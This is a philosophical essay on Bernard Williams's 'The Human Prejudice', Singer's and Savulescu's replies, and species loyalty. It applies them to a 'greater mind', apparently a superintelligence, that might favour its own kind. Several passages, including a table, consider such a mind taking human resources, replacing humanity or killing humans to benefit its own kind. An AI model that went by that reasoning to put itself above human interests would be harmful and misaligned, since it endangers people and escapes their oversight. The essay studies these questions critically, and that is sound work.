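Singer and many other utilitarians appeal to an *ideal observer*, who knows everything and has no favourites. We tend to care less about suffering the further it is from us in location, nationality or species. The observer is supposed to correct this by giving all suffering equal weight.

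Williams asks what it would be like to be this observer. Every creature's pain would be as vivid to you as your own, and he thinks even a few seconds of this would be an unendurable nightmare. He says that if we let this view of suffering guide us, we would annihilate the planet if we could, along with any other planet with as much suffering. He concludes that our inability to care equally about all suffering is a condition of our sanity, not a prejudice. We can still extend our sympathy to strangers and animals, but we do so as humans, which is why we call it "humane".

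Singer and Savulescu both object that Williams's observer notices only suffering. Suppose a world contains 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. Someone who only wants less suffering would prefer an empty world, because 0 is less than 40. Singer also counts happiness, so he compares a balance of +60 with 0 and prefers the world to an empty one. He says only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who counts both to want to destroy the world.

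Grau thinks this reply misses the point. He thinks Williams chose the simplest observer because the problem affects every kind of observer. In his view, any observer remotely like us would be in such torment that also feeling the world's pleasures would be little comfort. Grau compares this with Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Ivan asks his brother whether he would make everyone happy in the end if it required torturing one small child to death. His brother says he wouldn't.

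This is convincing as an account of what humans can bear. Savulescu replies that Singer manages to exist while trying to care about all suffering, but as Grau says, accepting a duty to care equally is different from feeling everyone's pain. It is less clear that the observer's torment would improve his judgement. A surgeon who felt every cut would probably operate badly, and we don't think her calm prevents her from knowing that cuts hurt.

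Unlike us, a greater mind might be able to keep track of every creature's pain and pleasure without being overwhelmed, and Williams's argument would then give it no reason to stop. If it were overwhelmed, its reason to end the world would apply equally to humans, whales and itself, and would not depend on anyone's loyalty.

Williams also objects that an observer who cared about all suffering would want us to stop animals from hurting one another. He thinks there is something crazy about policing nature like this. But Grau quotes McMahan as inclined to think that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out. Grau doubts that argument will ever settle such disagreements, because when a theory conflicts with our habits, some philosophers trust the theory and others take the conflict as evidence against it.

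### Three kinds of visitor

Near the end of *The Human Prejudice*, Williams imagines aliens who can argue with us. If they just want to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quotes the philosopher Max Stirner, who said a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down.

The first difficult visitors are kind but disgusting. Their faces seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live quite closely with us. A philosopher might say that only their kindness matters morally. But the visitors might also want to make the whole world more like themselves, and we might never get used to them.

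The second visitors are reasonable, benevolent and fairly good-looking, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that such societies don't last if a species asserts itself too much or keeps too much cultural independence. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and of some of our customs.

Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters. The collaborators, who would probably include the utilitarians, think the aliens are right. The resisters' slogan is "Defend humanity", and Williams compares them to members of an ethnic group who don't want a larger group to absorb them. He thinks the resisters are appealing to loyalty to our species, which we already care about. We rarely have to mention this loyalty because no other animal can appeal to loyalty to its own species.

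Some philosophers hope for moral principles that any rational being could accept. Williams points out that we might share such principles with the aliens and still be unable to live with them, in which case both sides could agree to keep their distance and not attack each other. But if we have to live together, the shared principles may not protect our customs, or even require the aliens to tolerate them, and then the collaborators would be right.

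In the last version, the benevolent aliens have studied our history and concluded that we will never improve, and that this part of the universe will never be better until they remove us. Williams doesn't say that fair-minded aliens would have to think this, but he doesn't see how a collaborator reluctant to agree could be sure her reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. He says the only question that seems to be left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

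Williams thinks that trying to justify every part of human life before a "higher court" will probably end in self-deception, if we think we have succeeded, or in self-hatred, when we realise that we always fail. This warning applies to some of the letters to superintelligence, in which the writers apologise for humanity and ask for time to improve it. But some people justify themselves without self-hatred. A doctor who has to explain an operation to an inquiry may learn from doing so, and may also be cleared.

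### Singer and Savulescu on the last question

Singer replies, in a line Grau quotes, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing us. But if removing us were the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should resist our tribal instincts and accept it.

Singer doesn't have to believe the aliens just because they are clever and kind. The second group of visitors could change our behaviour painlessly, so the third group would have to explain why they couldn't do the same. But if the third group simply wanted to replace us with happier beings, this objection would not help Singer, whose way of adding up everyone's interests might well favour the replacement.

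Savulescu thinks a human may resist even if the aliens are morally right. A soldier might have a moral duty to die for his country but have more reason, all things considered, to desert, because his own life matters so much to him. Grau objects that this answers a different question, since Williams wanted to know whether someone who believes in universal principles could justify resistance morally. Grau seems right, and an appeal to self-interest also would not persuade the aliens, who have interests of their own.

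Elsewhere in the chapter, Savulescu accepts much of the argument from greater capacities. Grau quotes him as saying that, on his view, "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". He also thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line. These views are consistent, but it is hard to see how someone who held them could object to a greater mind that put itself first.

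Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that Singer and McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay, and connects it with his criticisms of moral theory. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, defends the essay against Savulescu. Grau has a similar aim but makes a modest claim for loyalty. He finds the case against factory farming completely convincing, and argues only that being human can matter morally. He doesn't try to say how much, and he allows that a non-human animal could sometimes have a status equal to or higher than a human's.

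These defences help Williams against the charge that he has a bad theory of what makes humans valuable, because he wasn't offering one. But they also make the essay less useful to anyone who has to address a greater mind. Williams is telling people who already care about humanity that they needn't be ashamed of caring.

### Loyalty on both sides

If species loyalty lets humans resist, it seems to let greater minds favour one another too. A greater mind that asked itself which side it was on could answer that it was on its own species' side. The visitors could adopt a slogan like the resisters' without misusing the idea any more than the resisters do. Nozick's suggestion that every species might put its own members first had the same problem.

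How dangerous this is depends on how much loyalty can justify. Pugh and colleagues imagine a fire where you can save only one of two victims. If one is a permanently unconscious human and the other a benevolent alien with all the abilities of a person, they think you must save the alien. If both are persons, it seems plausible that you may save the human. They suggest that you owe fellow humans something extra because of the history in which our species developed its special abilities, much as you might save your brother before two strangers. But this extra reason is weak and applies only after you have met your duties to everyone who is a person.

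McMahan doubts that belonging to a species could matter in this way. Pugh and colleagues report his view that, if it did, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for our own species and would not change what we owe to other species.

We can compare what loyalties of different strengths would allow each side to do:

| If loyalty can justify | A human may | A greater mind may |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking ties | Save one human rather than one alien with as much to lose | Save one of its own rather than one human with as much to lose |
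| Saving fewer lives | Save one human rather than two aliens | Save one of its own rather than two humans |
| Killing outsiders | Kill aliens to benefit humans | Kill humans to benefit its own kind |

We have most to fear from the last row, since a greater mind would be much better at killing outsiders than we are. We are safer if loyalty can only break ties, because a greater mind then couldn't cite its loyalty as a reason to kill us. But we couldn't cite ours as a reason to mistreat animals either, and our protection would have to come from something other than loyalty, such as our pain or our personhood.

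Killing to benefit your own kind is different from killing to defend them. A woman may fight off a man who attacks her son, but she may not kill a stranger to get her son a new kidney. Williams's resisters are defending themselves, so even a fairly weak loyalty might justify their resistance. But that wouldn't mean the attacker has to stop, since both sides can be in the right, like the tiger and the man it attacks in Stirner's example.

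### Respecting someone else's loyalty

A greater mind might respect our loyalty to humanity without sharing it. If a father swims to his own daughter rather than to another drowning girl, a stranger on the beach can understand why and won't blame him, even though she has no special tie to his daughter.

An impartial mind could also have a reason to leave such attachments alone. Singer, who thinks everyone's interests count equally, accepts that parents should usually put their own children first. According to a 2010 review in The New York Review of Books, he thinks such attachments are among the greatest sources of happiness, and that people would be worse off if they treated their families no differently from strangers. A greater mind could reason the same way about humans' special concern for one another. Because human lives would go worse without these loyalties, it might let humans run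 their own hospitals and raise their own children, and not punish them for resisting.

This is an impartial reason, because it would apply equally to loyal aliens. But it gives humans only limited protection. The stranger on the beach doesn't blame the father. If she is a lifeguard with time to save only one girl, though, his love doesn't oblige her to choose his daughter. She should take his grief into account, along with the grief of the other girl's parents. Similarly, a greater mind could fully understand why we wanted humankind to survive and still decide that something else mattered more.

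Singer also holds that parents may not buy their own children luxuries while other people lack basic necessities. If humans used most of the Earth's resources while billions of other sentient beings went without, a greater mind could respect our loyalty and still take some of those resources away.

The greater mind would also want to know whether our loyalty deserved respect. Pugh and colleagues point out that it would be wrong to save one drowning person rather than two because the one shares the rescuer's race. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university course notes, raises a similar objection about which group loyalties are acceptable and why loyalty to humanity should need no defence when other departures from equality do. Humans could answer that their loyalty improves many lives and needn't involve cruelty. But they would then be justifying themselves,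 which Williams hoped they could avoid.

Williams's second group of visitors might reject even this answer. They respect our feelings, but they have learned from long experience that loyalties like ours lead to injustice. We would need to show that they were wrong about the effects of such loyalties, or ask to live apart from them. A greater mind that had no need of our land could easily agree to the separation.

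### What remains without a cosmic judge

If nothing is important absolutely, then a greater mind isn't absolutely more important than we are. It can't claim that its poems matter more than ours, or that the galaxy would be better without us, unless it says to whom or for whom. This rules out one version of the argument from greater capacities, but it also means we can't reply that the universe would be worse without us.

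Other arguments against us don't depend on a cosmic point of view. A woman who thinks humans treat chickens terribly, for example, is judging as a human who cares about chickens. The course notes point out that the judgement that humans aren't more important than animals can come from a human point of view, as can the opposite judgement. Singer borrows the phrase "the point of view of the universe" from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, but according to the review in The New York Review of Books, he uses it only as a metaphor for our ability to care impartially about every being that can feel.

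Williams could accept this and say that caring about suffering then has no firmer foundation than caring about humans. In one way he may be right, since we might have no further reason to give for either. But an appeal to suffering, unlike an appeal to loyalty, can still persuade minds outside the group.

Williams's account of reasons makes even this uncertain. As Grau explains, Williams held that you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead you to it from what already motivates you. Savulescu objects that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to start caring. Grau replies that deliberation can use imagination and can change what people want, so there may be many ways such parents could come to care.

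A greater mind might also come to care about humans by reasoning from its existing motives, perhaps loyalty to its friends or dislike of its own pain. But if none of its motives could lead it to care about us, then on Williams's account it would have no reason to spare us and wouldn't be overlooking anything.

Singer can't easily disagree. He once wrote that any rational being can come to see that its own interests matter no more than the similar interests of others, which would give a greater mind a reason to consider human interests whatever it wanted. But the review in The New York Review of Books describes him as ending up closer to the view that reasons depend on desires, so that someone who doesn't care about others isn't being irrational. The reviewer thinks this is a mistake. When people read Singer and give up meat because they realise they care about human pain but ignore animal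 pain, reasoning seems to have changed what they want. The same reasoning might persuade a greater mind that hated its own pain, but not one that had never been bothered by anything.
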